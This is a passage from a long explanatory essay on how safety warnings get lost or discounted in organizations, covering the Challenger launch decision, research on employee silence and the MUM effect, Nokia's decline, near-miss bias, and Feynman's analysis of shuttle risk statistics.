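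Erosion alone would not destroy a shuttle. Gas also had to pass the eroded primary ring and then burn the secondary ring, and the Academies put the chance of each at 29 percent. Multiplying these by the chance of erosion gives about 8 percent per joint. The burned secondary ring then had to fail, and nobody had data on how likely that was because none had ever failed. If the chance was one in four, at least one of the six joints would fail on about 11 percent of such launches.

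Dalal and colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31 degrees, and that waiting until the joints reached 60 degrees would have reduced it to about 2 percent. These figures are uncertain, since 31 degrees was 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight. The Academies' 90 percent interval for the chance of erosion at that temperature runs from about one half to one. Even so, the estimate shows why it was wrong to demand proof that the motor would fail. At a 13 percent risk, about seven launches in eight would avoid this failure, so even a perfect analysis could not have provided that proof.

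### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in data display, thought that Thiokol's engineers had the right theory but presented it badly. In his book *Visual Explanations*, he examined the 13 charts they had prepared for the call. None of them showed O-ring damage against temperature across the flights, and 92 percent of the launch temperatures were missing. He drew the scatterplot he thought they should have shown, which plotted a damage score against temperature for every flight. If the engineers had made it, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

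Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn it. They knew the ring temperatures of only two damaged flights, the ones at 53 and 75 degrees. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data that might explain the damage, but he received none of it. Even with air temperatures, someone would have had to calculate each ring's temperature from how long the shuttle had stood on the pad and in what weather. In January 1985, for example, the air had warmed to 64 degrees by launch while the rings were still at 53.

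This also casts doubt on the claim in Dalal and colleagues' paper that a plot of all seven damaged flights played an important role in the call. If the charts gave temperatures for only two flights, the participants were probably comparing those two. The mistake would be the same, since they had no undamaged flights for comparison.

Robison and colleagues also argue that Tufte measured the wrong thing. His scores combine erosion, heating and leakage, but the engineers feared a ring would not seal at all. The October 1985 flight left light gray soot along an arc of 30 to 40 degrees, while the cold flight left blackened grease along much longer arcs. A third charge, that Tufte mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures, looks weaker because the data published after the accident gave a joint temperature for every flight, and Tufte labeled his axis as joint temperature.

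Boisjoly was defending himself in this paper, but the point about missing data is a good answer to Tufte's accusation of incompetence. The missing data do not excuse Thiokol and NASA as organizations, because they had a year after the first cold-weather launch to assemble the temperatures, and the commission found that neither had done the analysis.

I doubt Tufte's chart would have been decisive even if someone had drawn it. Mulloy already accepted that the rings would suffer damage but argued that the joint would seal anyway. Some tests supported him. Rings had sealed at 30 degrees in two laboratory tests with cold gas, though the tests did not use a real joint. Four motors fired on the ground with their rings at 47 to 50 degrees had shown no leakage, but technicians had smoothed the putty in those motors, which they did not do for flights.

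The 53-degree limit was easy to challenge because Thiokol's own ground tests had gone below it. McDonald understood why NASA "took issue with the 53", but not why it would accept a launch below 40, which he believed was the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. Mulloy answered that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55. McDonald told him this was "asinine", since so much propellant would barely cool even if the air stayed at 100 below zero for hours. The forecast was 14 degrees below the 40-degree limit, so this objection did not depend on statistics. But McDonald raised it with the NASA managers beside him at Kennedy Space Center while the line to Utah was muted.

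### What the procedure let through

The launch rules set a minimum air temperature of 31 degrees but no minimum for the booster joints. So when Thiokol withdrew its objection, Mulloy saw no rule that the launch would break and no need for a waiver. Between 7 and 9 the next morning, a crew inspecting the ice pointed an infrared thermometer at the boosters. It read about 25 degrees on the left booster and about 8 degrees near the bottom of the right one, whose lowest field joint later failed. The crew did not report these readings because no rule covered surface temperature either.

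The procedure also let a company's manager speak for its engineers. Kilminster normally signed Thiokol's readiness documents, and his signature was enough. Nobody polled the engineers before he reversed their recommendation. Reinartz's question to everyone on the line was a poor substitute, because an engineer who objected would have had to contradict his own vice president in front of the customer. Every site was on mute during the caucus, so Hardy and Mulloy could not hear that Thompson and Boisjoly were still objecting.

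### Who was never told

At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich and told him that rough seas were driving back the booster recovery ships and that NASA might lose some parachutes. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings. He had to discuss recovery weather because the launch rules listed it as an advisory item, but he considered the seals a settled matter for his own level of management.

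At five the next morning, Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the cold and that the matter was resolved. Lucas saw Kilminster's fax. He also learned that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended against launching below 53 degrees, but he told neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters. Reinartz reported directly to Aldrich, and Lucas was not part of that reporting chain.

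Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and the director of Kennedy Space Center all told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree limit. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Officials who have just lost a crew are bound to say something like this, and Aldrich did launch that morning despite Rockwell's doubts about the ice. But Rockwell had never clearly said no. Thiokol's original recommendation, by contrast, was in writing and gave a specific temperature limit, and Hardy had refused to launch against it even though he disagreed with it.

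## What happens to a warning as it moves up a hierarchy?

Thiokol recommended in writing against launching Challenger, but the recommendation never reached the people who gave the final approval. Researchers have studied how information gets lost on its way up an organization since the 1950s, mostly in companies and government offices where no lives were at stake. They found that this happens partly because people keep quiet, but that it can also happen when everyone is honest and nobody is afraid.

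### Losses that nobody intends

Large organizations divide their work so that nobody has to know everything. People in one department can't easily see what another is doing, and often wouldn't understand it if they could, because each specialty has its own vocabulary. This is the core of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. She adds that the usual remedy, more reporting, can make the problem worse, because people who receive more paper than they can read start to rely on summaries and signatures, as the shuttle's managers relied on the acceptable-risk label.

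Structural secrecy leaves managers dependent on what other people send them. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described a process they called uncertainty absorption, in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient can't check the reasoning and can only decide whether to trust the sender.

The factory fitter, for example, knew how often the relief valve stuck and how sure he was that something was wrong. By the time his warning reached the director, those details were gone and it looked like a plain fact about maintenance. Nobody had lied, and some summarizing was necessary because a director who read every fitter's notes would have no time for other work. But March and Simon saw that summarizing gives people power, because whoever draws the conclusion largely determines what everyone above them treats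 as true.

In a real example from the Columbia board's report, the engineers who assessed the foam strike had test data only for far smaller pieces. Near the bottom of one slide, they noted that the foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. In the slide's title, they wrote that the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the predictions probably overstated the damage. The mission's managers then heard a short oral summary that reduced the analysis to a finding that the foam posed no danger to the flight.

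### How much survives several levels

In the 1960s three economists treated such losses as a matter of arithmetic. Gordon Tullock did so in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), Anthony Downs in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), and Oliver Williamson in a 1967 article on why firms don't grow without limit. They were as interested in orders losing force on the way down as in reports losing content on the way up. If each level passes on a share *r* of what it receives, then after *n* levels the share that survives is

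*r*ⁿ

Downs imagined a bureau with seven ranks in which each official screened out half of the information that came in. After six steps, 1/64 of the original information, or less than 2 percent, would be left. Williamson used the same compounding to explain the size of firms. A bigger firm needs more levels, each level loses some control, and at some point the losses outweigh the gains from growing.

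Even small losses at each level compound. If every level passes on 80 percent of what it receives, 64 percent of the original remains after two levels, 51 percent after three, and 33 percent after five.

That third could be the share of a message's content that reaches the director, who would then always hear something, though perhaps not the part that mattered. For a warning, it is often more useful to read the third as the chance that the message arrives at all. A worried engineer five levels down would then have a one in three chance of being heard.

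Suppose the engineer can also send the warning by a second route, such as a safety department with its own five levels. Each route fails about 67 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both routes fail about 45 percent of the time (0.67 × 0.67), so the warning has about a 55 percent chance of arriving. A third route would raise this to about 70 percent. With only one route, the organization could reach 51 percent by removing two of the five levels, or 59 percent by persuading every level to pass on 90 percent of warnings instead of 80.

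Independence is a strong assumption. If the two routes run separately for three levels and then pass through the same two managers, the warning has only about a 49 percent chance of arriving. If everyone on both routes holds the same mistaken belief, the second route may add nothing. At NASA, a second report of O-ring erosion would have met the same official finding that erosion was acceptable.

The model also shows how little an executive can conclude from silence. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden problem. If she would hear about such a problem only a third of the time, then hearing nothing should lower her estimate to about 7 percent. She may well lower it much further.

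### Why managers have to filter

No hierarchy could work without filtering, though using a single *r* for every message makes it look like pure loss. Suppose each manager has eight subordinates, and everyone can deal with about the same number of items a week. Each person can then pass up only about one item in eight, or the manager above would be swamped. An executive five levels up has 32,768 people at the bottom of the hierarchy. If everyone below the executive chose items at random, about one item in 32,768 would get to the top.

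Companies function because managers don't choose at random what to pass on. A good manager passes on nearly every serious warning and very little else. Safety therefore depends on how *r* for serious warnings compares with *r* for everything else, but the economists' formula uses a single *r* for both.

Some warnings are wrong. Suppose employees send up 100 in a year, ten of them about a real danger, and managers can't tell which ones. If one route passes 33 percent of warnings, about three real ones reach the executive along with 30 false alarms. A second route raises the totals to five or six real ones and 49 false alarms. The executive learns of two more dangers but has to investigate about 20 more false alarms. The extra work could easily be worthwhile when the danger is an exploding rocket, but less so when it is a late delivery. A supervisor who stops a warning isn't necessarily at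 fault, since he may have checked the valve and found nothing wrong.

Random loss would at least leave the executive with a fair sample. The psychological research suggests that she gets a biased one.

### Reluctance to carry bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the "MUM effect", from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". In their experiment, participants learned that a stranger who was due to arrive should call home about some news, which was either good or bad. Participants were more willing to tell the stranger which kind of news it was when it was good. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser wanted to rule out other reasons for holding back, such as the recipient's past behavior, a working relationship, or an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger.

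Later work found the same reluctance in other settings. In the 1970s researchers dropped postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports that finders returned cards with good news more often than cards with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. Dibble's dissertation, *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (2008), adds three studies and calls the effect robust.

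It is less certain why people hold back, though they may want to avoid looking bad or dislike upsetting someone. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 people had good or bad news for someone who contacted them face to face, by text message or by email. Participants were more reluctant to share bad news than good news, and the channel made no difference. The results were more consistent with a private fear of distressing the recipient than with a concern for appearances.

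If that is right, people may also shield a manager they like from bad news, for much the same reason that they would shield a friend. However, these experiments mostly involve single messages between people who don't work together, so they can't show how strong the effect is between an engineer and a vice president. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews older workplace research, which found that subordinates played down negative information when they reported to their superiors. They seemed to do it most when they wanted promotion or didn't trust their supervisor, although the evidence on this was inconsistent. Ambitious employees probably also fill the middle levels, through which other people's warnings have to pass.

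A modest bias at each level becomes a large one over several levels, even if no manager does anything drastic. Suppose half of a company's projects are in trouble, and each level passes on 95 percent of good reports and 80 percent of bad ones. After five levels, 77 percent of the good reports have survived but only 33 percent of the bad ones. A chief executive who relied on the reports that reached her would conclude that about three projects in ten are in trouble.

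### Fear, futility and unwritten rules

Often nobody sends a warning in the first place. Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also studying part-time for business degrees at a large urban university. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) recalled at least one time when they felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a superior. Only about half said they were generally comfortable raising problems at work.

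The most common reason for staying silent was fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" (30 percent), not fear of losing a job or a promotion. People also feared damaging a relationship they relied on (27.5 percent), thought that speaking up would change nothing (25 percent), mentioned retaliation (22.5 percent), or didn't want to hurt or embarrass somebody else (20 percent). Most gave more than one reason. They worried that a label might, for example, lead colleagues to stop sharing information or cooperating, until the job became hard to do.

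Different reasons for silence call for different responses. A promise not to punish anyone might reassure people who fear retaliation, but it gives people who think managers won't act no reason to speak up. An employee at an internet consulting firm recalled that "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up." Of the 34 who had kept silent, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. People who know about the same problem therefore don't decide independently whether to report it, so a warning can fail to reach the top even when many people could raise it.

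The 85 percent figure is a weak measure of how common silence is. The sample was small and young, and the interviewers recruited students by saying the study was about speaking up at work, which might have attracted people with a story to tell. The figure also counts anyone who had held back even once. The issues people held back were mostly a colleague's or boss's performance, the way the organization worked, and pay. Twenty percent mentioned ethics or fairness, and the paper has no category for physical danger. The study is valuable for the reasons people gave for their silence, some of which larger studies have since examined.

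Detert and Edmondson (2011) argue in *Implicit Voice Theories* that much silence comes from unexamined beliefs about when it is risky or inappropriate to speak to a superior, rather than from weighing the risks. In the first of four studies, they interviewed employees at one corporation. HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* describes it as a multinational high-tech company where they spoke to more than 230 employees. Employees held back even ideas for improving the work, which one wouldn't expect a manager to resent. A survey then tested whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs, and two more studies developed questionnaires for five of those beliefs. The answers helped predict who stayed silent, even after accounting for other known causes.

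*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's notes on the paper, lists the five:

- The boss will take criticism of the work personally.
- You need solid data, or a solution, before you speak.
- You don't go over the boss's head.
- You don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will harm your career.

Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes researchers who observed that people sometimes experience reluctance to speak up as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than as fear. Someone who feels this way might honestly deny being afraid to speak.

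At the Challenger teleconference, NASA's managers pressed Boisjoly to put a number on his concern. An engineer who believes it is unprofessional to raise a worry without data takes on that burden of proof without being pressed. He waits for more evidence, which for a rare failure may not come until after the accident. Likewise, anyone who believes in never going over the boss's head won't use a second reporting route, even if the company has set one up.

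Most of this research shows that silence is correlated with certain beliefs and certain kinds of boss, but not which causes which. One exception is a laboratory experiment described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran the experiment, along with a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees across many industries. They found that people who felt powerless were more likely to stay silent, though less so when their supervisor seemed open to hearing from them.

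The larger reviews broadly support the interviews. *When Is Silence Golden?* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) combined 168 samples totaling 63,134 employees. Conditions that inhibit people, especially a lack of psychological safety (the belief that one can speak without being punished or humiliated), explained much of the variation in silence. Conditions that energize people, such as autonomy, explained more of the variation in speaking up. Hao and colleagues conclude that silence and speaking up are separate things. A company could therefore get more suggestions and still not hear about its worst problem, because the people who know about it don't feel safe speaking up.

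*Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022) reviews 158 papers published from 2014 to 2021. One study it covers, of 33 countries, found that fear-based silence was no more common in cultures that accept large differences in power. This makes it harder to dismiss silence as a problem of deferential societies. The review deliberately covers only informal communication to superiors that aims at improvement, and leaves out reports to outsiders. Very little of this literature follows a single warning from the person who first had it to the person who should have acted on it.

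### Nokia, 2005 to 2010

In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) study how Nokia lost the smartphone market. Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones at the end of 2007, but its share had fallen to 34 percent by 2010. Between November 2012 and February 2014, Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews, averaging about 80 minutes, with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. To reduce hindsight bias, they asked people at several levels to describe the same events separately. They also checked the accounts against internal documents and nearly 1,000 articles and books.

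Nokia's leaders knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and the chief executive kept demanding a touch-screen phone. But they misjudged their own company. The company's old operating system, Symbian, was hard to improve, and its replacement was years away. The engineers and software managers understood this much better than the executives did.

Vuori and Huy attribute the gap to two kinds of fear. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders, so they pressed for faster work and set deadlines that the software teams could not meet. Middle managers had little fear of Apple, whose first phone lacked the fast 3G connection that Nokia's phones had. They feared their superiors, some of whom were known for shouting and pounding tables, and colleagues competing for the same resources, so they promised what the executives asked for.

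People distorted or withheld bad news. One manager described a supervisor telling staff to move data points on charts to make them look better. "Top management was directly lied to", the manager said. Some units knew they were running late but waited for another unit to admit a delay first, so that they could take extra weeks without blame. Other people kept quiet in meetings. One recalled wanting to challenge an absurd deadline, feeling his heart race, and saying nothing.

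Managers who told the truth lost influence. When one software manager said that his group could not build so many phones in the time allowed, someone else promised to do it, and the executives cut the first manager's responsibilities. A top manager later explained that in a crisis you listen to people who have a clear plan. He probably had trouble telling honest managers from indecisive ones.

Phones came out one or two years late, but in every review they were supposedly a month or two from being ready. One top manager said this was why the company never began larger repairs that would have taken six months. A six-month project looks foolish when the product seems about to ship. In 2009 the flagship N97 phone came out and barely worked, which surprised the executives.

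The formula *r*ⁿ describes only the loss of warnings, but Nokia's leaders also received a steady supply of false reassurance. The share of warnings that each level passed on was not fixed either, because the executives lowered it whenever they pressed harder or rewarded an optimist. They also withheld information from the people below them. One admitted that he could not say publicly that Symbian was no good, for fear of hurting its sales and the staff's faith in it, so the middle managers had less reason to think that bad news was urgent.

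Downs had pointed out that experienced officials correct for this kind of bias by discounting what their subordinates tell them. Nokia's top managers could not easily tell how much to discount. By their own account they understood little about software, so they could not judge from a prototype how much work remained. Vuori and Huy contrast them with Steve Jobs, who also frightened his managers at Apple but followed the iPhone's development closely enough that they could not easily mislead him. Vuori and Huy didn't interview Apple's managers, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it implies that fear does the most damage when the person at the top has no other way to learn how the work is going.

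Vuori and Huy asked some of the middle managers directly whether they had kept quiet out of calculation or simply out of fear. One said he knew the delay would hurt him more later, and compared his silence to putting off a visit to the dentist. This matters for the dispute between Vaughan and those who blame amoral calculation, because these managers knew the facts and didn't accept the problem as normal, yet they didn't coolly choose concealment as the best option.

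These recollections need some caution because everyone interviewed knew the outcome. It is more comfortable for a middle manager to remember fear than careerism, and for an executive to remember being misled. Vuori and Huy tried to test their account. They showed it to 23 of the people involved, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers, asking especially for disagreement. Only 37 replied, 34 of them in support. Some of the evidence dates from before the collapse, including press reports and personal notes from 2005 to 2007 that describe fear inside the company.

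Nokia is a single case of commercial failure, and Vuori and Huy don't claim that fear was the only cause. They expect the pattern to be weaker where mistakes show quickly, as on a flight deck or in an emergency ward, because false reports there do immediate harm. A false report could go undetected for months in software, and for much longer if it concerned the risk of a rare accident, because the operation would keep succeeding almost every time.

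## Why does getting away with a risk make it look safe?

A long run of successes can also mislead people who have accurate information, because a risk that has done no harm starts to feel smaller than it is.

### Judging a gamble by how it turned out

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University's business school, tested this effect in a series of experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They started from the foam that struck shuttles for years before the Columbia disaster. In their summary in *Management Insights* (2008), they argue that those missions were near misses rather than successes. They stress the role of chance in near misses.

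In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and space-industry contractors judged a fictional project manager named Chris, who was short of time and launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings. In the first, the mission went smoothly. In the second, the flaw caused trouble, but the craft happened to be aligned with the sun in a way that let it keep transmitting. In the third, the alignment was unlucky and the mission failed. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2011 that readers praised Chris as readily after the near miss as after the trouble-free flight. When the mission failed, they thought less of Chris and were less willing to recommend a promotion. An organization that judges people this way will promote managers who took risks and got lucky,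 and those managers will make its later decisions.

Another experiment put participants in charge of a simulated Mars rover. Each morning they saw a weather report and chose whether to drive. One report gave a 95 percent chance of a severe sandstorm, and such a storm would have a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms unharmed. Three-quarters of them drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

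The people who had heard about the earlier storms were more comfortable with the risk, even though both groups said they knew it was 40 percent. They could reasonably have inferred from the rover's history that it was sturdier than that figure implied, but that doesn't seem to be what happened. Dillon suggests in *Close encounters* that near misses mainly change how dangerous an event feels, rather than how likely people think it is. If so, an organization could ask its staff to estimate the probability of a failure every year, get the same answer, and not notice that they had become more willing to risk it.

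### Hurricanes that missed

*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) examines how near misses affect decisions about houses instead of spacecraft. *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), a news item from ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes the first study. About 100 people, some of them MBA students, imagined that they had just bought a home in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to buy flood insurance. One group heard nothing about past storms, another heard of a near miss the year before, and the third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who knew of near misses were less likely to buy insurance. In a second study, about whether to evacuate, the researchers varied the stated probability of damage, and near misses still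 had a strong effect.

The mistake is clearer here than with the rover. Homeowners learn something about their roof when it holds up in a hurricane, but not when the hurricane turns out to sea.

The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon calls the first a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one.

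But a vulnerable near miss, one with obvious bad consequences, may only remove the false reassurance that harmless ones create. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports an experiment in which people who heard about a harmless near miss protected themselves less than people who heard about a vulnerable one or about none. The last two groups behaved much alike, so a safety manager who circulates frightening stories about close calls may only bring staff back to where they started. Hearing about a harmless near miss also made people more optimistic in general without changing their basic willingness to take risks, which may explain the complacency.

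These participants were reacting to invented events, so it matters whether people behave this way after real ones. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida, conducted in 2019 while Dorian was approaching. The storm never made landfall there, and when the researchers surveyed 255 of the same households again months later, people worried less about flooding. But anyone would worry less once the storm had gone, and without interviews from before Dorian, the study can't show whether the miss left people more complacent than they had been before the threat.

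Dillon also cites a contrary finding by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave again.

Madsen and other researchers examined NASA's records of anomalies on its unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. According to the engineering magazine Design World, NASA was better at recognizing near misses, instead of treating them as successes, when its leaders stressed the importance of the project and of safety. This is a correlation within one agency, but it involves judgments people made on the job. Tinsley has since written that dysfunctional leadership is sometimes to blame when organizations ignore near misses, but that more basic psychology is also involved.

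Most of this evidence comes from a small group of collaborators. A different team working in radiation oncology, Jung and colleagues, also found that people do not process or report all near misses the same way, according to a summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Resilience vs. vulnerability* (2021).

### What 24 safe flights could prove

A good safety record is still evidence, and simple statistics can show how strong it is. Suppose that every shuttle flight had the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, and that the flights were independent of one another. The chance of *n* safe flights in a row would be

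(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

The record therefore could not rule out a loss rate of nearly one flight in eight. For long runs, the highest rate that can't be ruled out is roughly 3 divided by the number of successes, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take some 820 years at one launch a day.

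The table shows how likely the shuttle's record was under different assumptions.

| True chance of losing a flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| About 1 in 8.5 | 5% |

A clean record does little to distinguish the first two rows, because it is likely under both. Someone who starts out thinking that risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 are equally plausible should, after 24 safe flights, put the probability of the lower risk at about 56 percent, up from 50. A loss on the 25th flight is much stronger evidence, because 24 safe flights followed by a loss are almost 800 times as likely at 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000.

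A run of successes can be strong evidence that a danger isn't common but almost worthless as evidence that it is extremely rare. An airline that has flown the same type of aircraft a million times without a crash has strong evidence that crashes are very rare. After only 24 flights without a crash, it would have evidence only that crashes aren't frequent.

### Feynman's appendix

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

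Engineers disagreed with one another, as well as with managers, about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. NASA's management claimed the chance was 1 in 100,000, while engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, and an independent engineer consulting for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable.

Feynman preferred to estimate risk from rockets' flight records. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early failures of new designs might bring this down to 1 in 50. Feynman thought great care might get it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk on each flight. Even at 1 in 100 per booster, there was about a 62 percent chance that 24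 flights would pass without a booster failure, so the clean record was no reason to think the shuttle's boosters were unusually reliable.

NASA's officials objected that those rockets were unmanned. They wrote in a 1985 document that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also preferred engineering judgment to numerical probabilities, yet they justified their confidence by citing the history of crewed flight. Feynman saw that it was inconsistent to reject one historical record and rely on another, much shorter one.

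Feynman also explained his comparison between flying with burned O-rings and Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort about the next. The risk stays at one in six if the player spins the cylinder before each shot, and rises to one in five after the first shot if the player doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because a roulette player knows the odds, while NASA could learn a little about its odds from each safe flight. But NASA also had physical evidence from inside the joints, which a roulette player lacks, that the design was not working as intended.

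Officials argued instead that the erosion showed a margin of safety. On the January 1985 flight, it had gone about a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, so they claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that this misused the term. An engineer designs a bridge to carry three times its expected load in case the load is heavier or the steel weaker than planned. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers never meant the rings to erode at all, so partial erosion was likewise no evidence of a safety factor.

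The calculated limit on erosion did not make the argument sound, because it came from a formula fitted to data on a similar material. Some measurements were twice what the formula predicted, and others were half.

Feynman found that standards had slipped in a similar way for the main engines. Originally, NASA certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run for twice that time without failure. Then cracks appeared in the blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit for those blades at the same 1,375 seconds. It also stopped treating a crack as a failure and counted only blades that broke completely. By that definition, no engine had failed. Feynman allowed that inspecting the blades and replacing cracked ones might be safe. But because NASA had changed the definition of failure, the record of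 zero failures was weaker evidence that the engines were safe.

Feynman suggested two possible reasons why management's figure was so low but didn't choose between them. NASA might have been trying to assure the government of its success to protect its funding, or managers might have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The first explanation is close to amoral calculation and the second fits Vaughan's account better, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

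His own estimate was a chance of failure "of the order of a percent". The shuttle flew 135 times before it was retired in 2011, and two of those flights were lost, a rate of about 1.5 percent, or 1 in 68. With so few losses, the 95 percent range is wide, from about 0.2 to 5 percent. The record still rules out the managers' figure, because at 1 in 100,000 the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

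### When the next flight is different

Even the upper limit of 12 percent was too generous to NASA, because it assumes that every flight carried the same risk. The shuttle launched in different weather with different payloads, and NASA changed its procedures over time, including the pressure of the leak check. A safe flight under one set of conditions may be weak evidence that a flight under another will be safe.

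The flight record shrinks quickly when only launches at similar temperatures are counted. Four of the earlier flights for which investigators had ring data launched with their joints at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or colder. None was lost, but four successes put the upper limit on the risk of losing a shuttle at about 53 percent. Only one shuttle had flown at 53 degrees, which gives an upper limit of 95 percent. None had flown near the 31 degrees predicted for Challenger's joints, so the flight record set no limit on the risk at that temperature. The only guides were laboratory tests of cold rubber, an understanding of how the joint worked, and extrapolations such as the regression on temperature.

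Feynman noted that the damage varied from flight to flight and joint to joint for reasons nobody understood. Officials were reassured when it stayed within the range they had seen before. Feynman thought the variation meant that some uncontrolled factor determined how bad the damage was, so it might be much worse on another flight. If you don't know which conditions matter, you can't know whether the next launch resembles the earlier ones.

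### The case for carrying on

Feynman's demand that NASA completely understand an anomaly before flying again is very strict. Complicated machines behave unexpectedly all the time, often harmlessly, and no organization could stop to fully explain every irregularity. Much of what engineers know about safe margins comes from machines that kept working when something went wrong.

Some alarms are false. *What Kind of Near-miss Was Ebola?*, an October 2014 AIHA article for workplace health specialists, discusses passengers whom airlines had removed from planes because they had flu-like symptoms and some connection to Africa. All had tested negative for Ebola so far, and most experts called these incidents false alarms. The article points out that this judgment would change in hindsight if a later passenger turned out to be infected. People deciding how to treat the next passenger can't yet know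 whether that will happen.

Feynman's analysis of the main engines is a better guide here than his strictest sentence about the O-rings. The engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, but he did not argue that each failure should have ended the program. Engineers had studied the faults and fixed many of them. Thirteen of the failures came in the first half of that running time and three in the second, and he accepted this as a sign of progress. He still guessed that at least one more surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so his guess implied a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. He learned from experience by counting the failures as well as the successes, and he did not assume that engineers had found the last problem.

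He also praised the team that checked the shuttle's flight software. An independent group tested each release as though it were a hostile customer, and treated any error found during testing as very serious, even though it had harmed nobody. He saw no sign in this work of the gradual self-deception he had found in the work on the boosters and engines.

An organization can also usually respond to an anomaly without shutting everything down. Dillon and Tinsley advise treating near misses as warning signals and using them to collect data that could reduce later risks, which is often possible without stopping work. Even Thiokol's engineers asked NASA only to wait for warmer weather, not to ground the shuttle until someone had redesigned the joint.

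## Did managers at General Motors and Boeing miss the warnings or overrule them?

General Motors (GM) could also have responded to a fault without stopping work. In 2005 it considered redesigning the head of its ignition keys, which would have made sudden engine shutoffs in its small cars much rarer for less than a dollar a car. GM rejected the change and did not recall the cars until 2014, after drivers and passengers had died. Investigators of that delay, and later of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, had to ask whether managers had failed to see the danger or had seen it and carried on. Vaughan and those who blame amoral calculation disagree on the same question.

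### How the ignition switch failed

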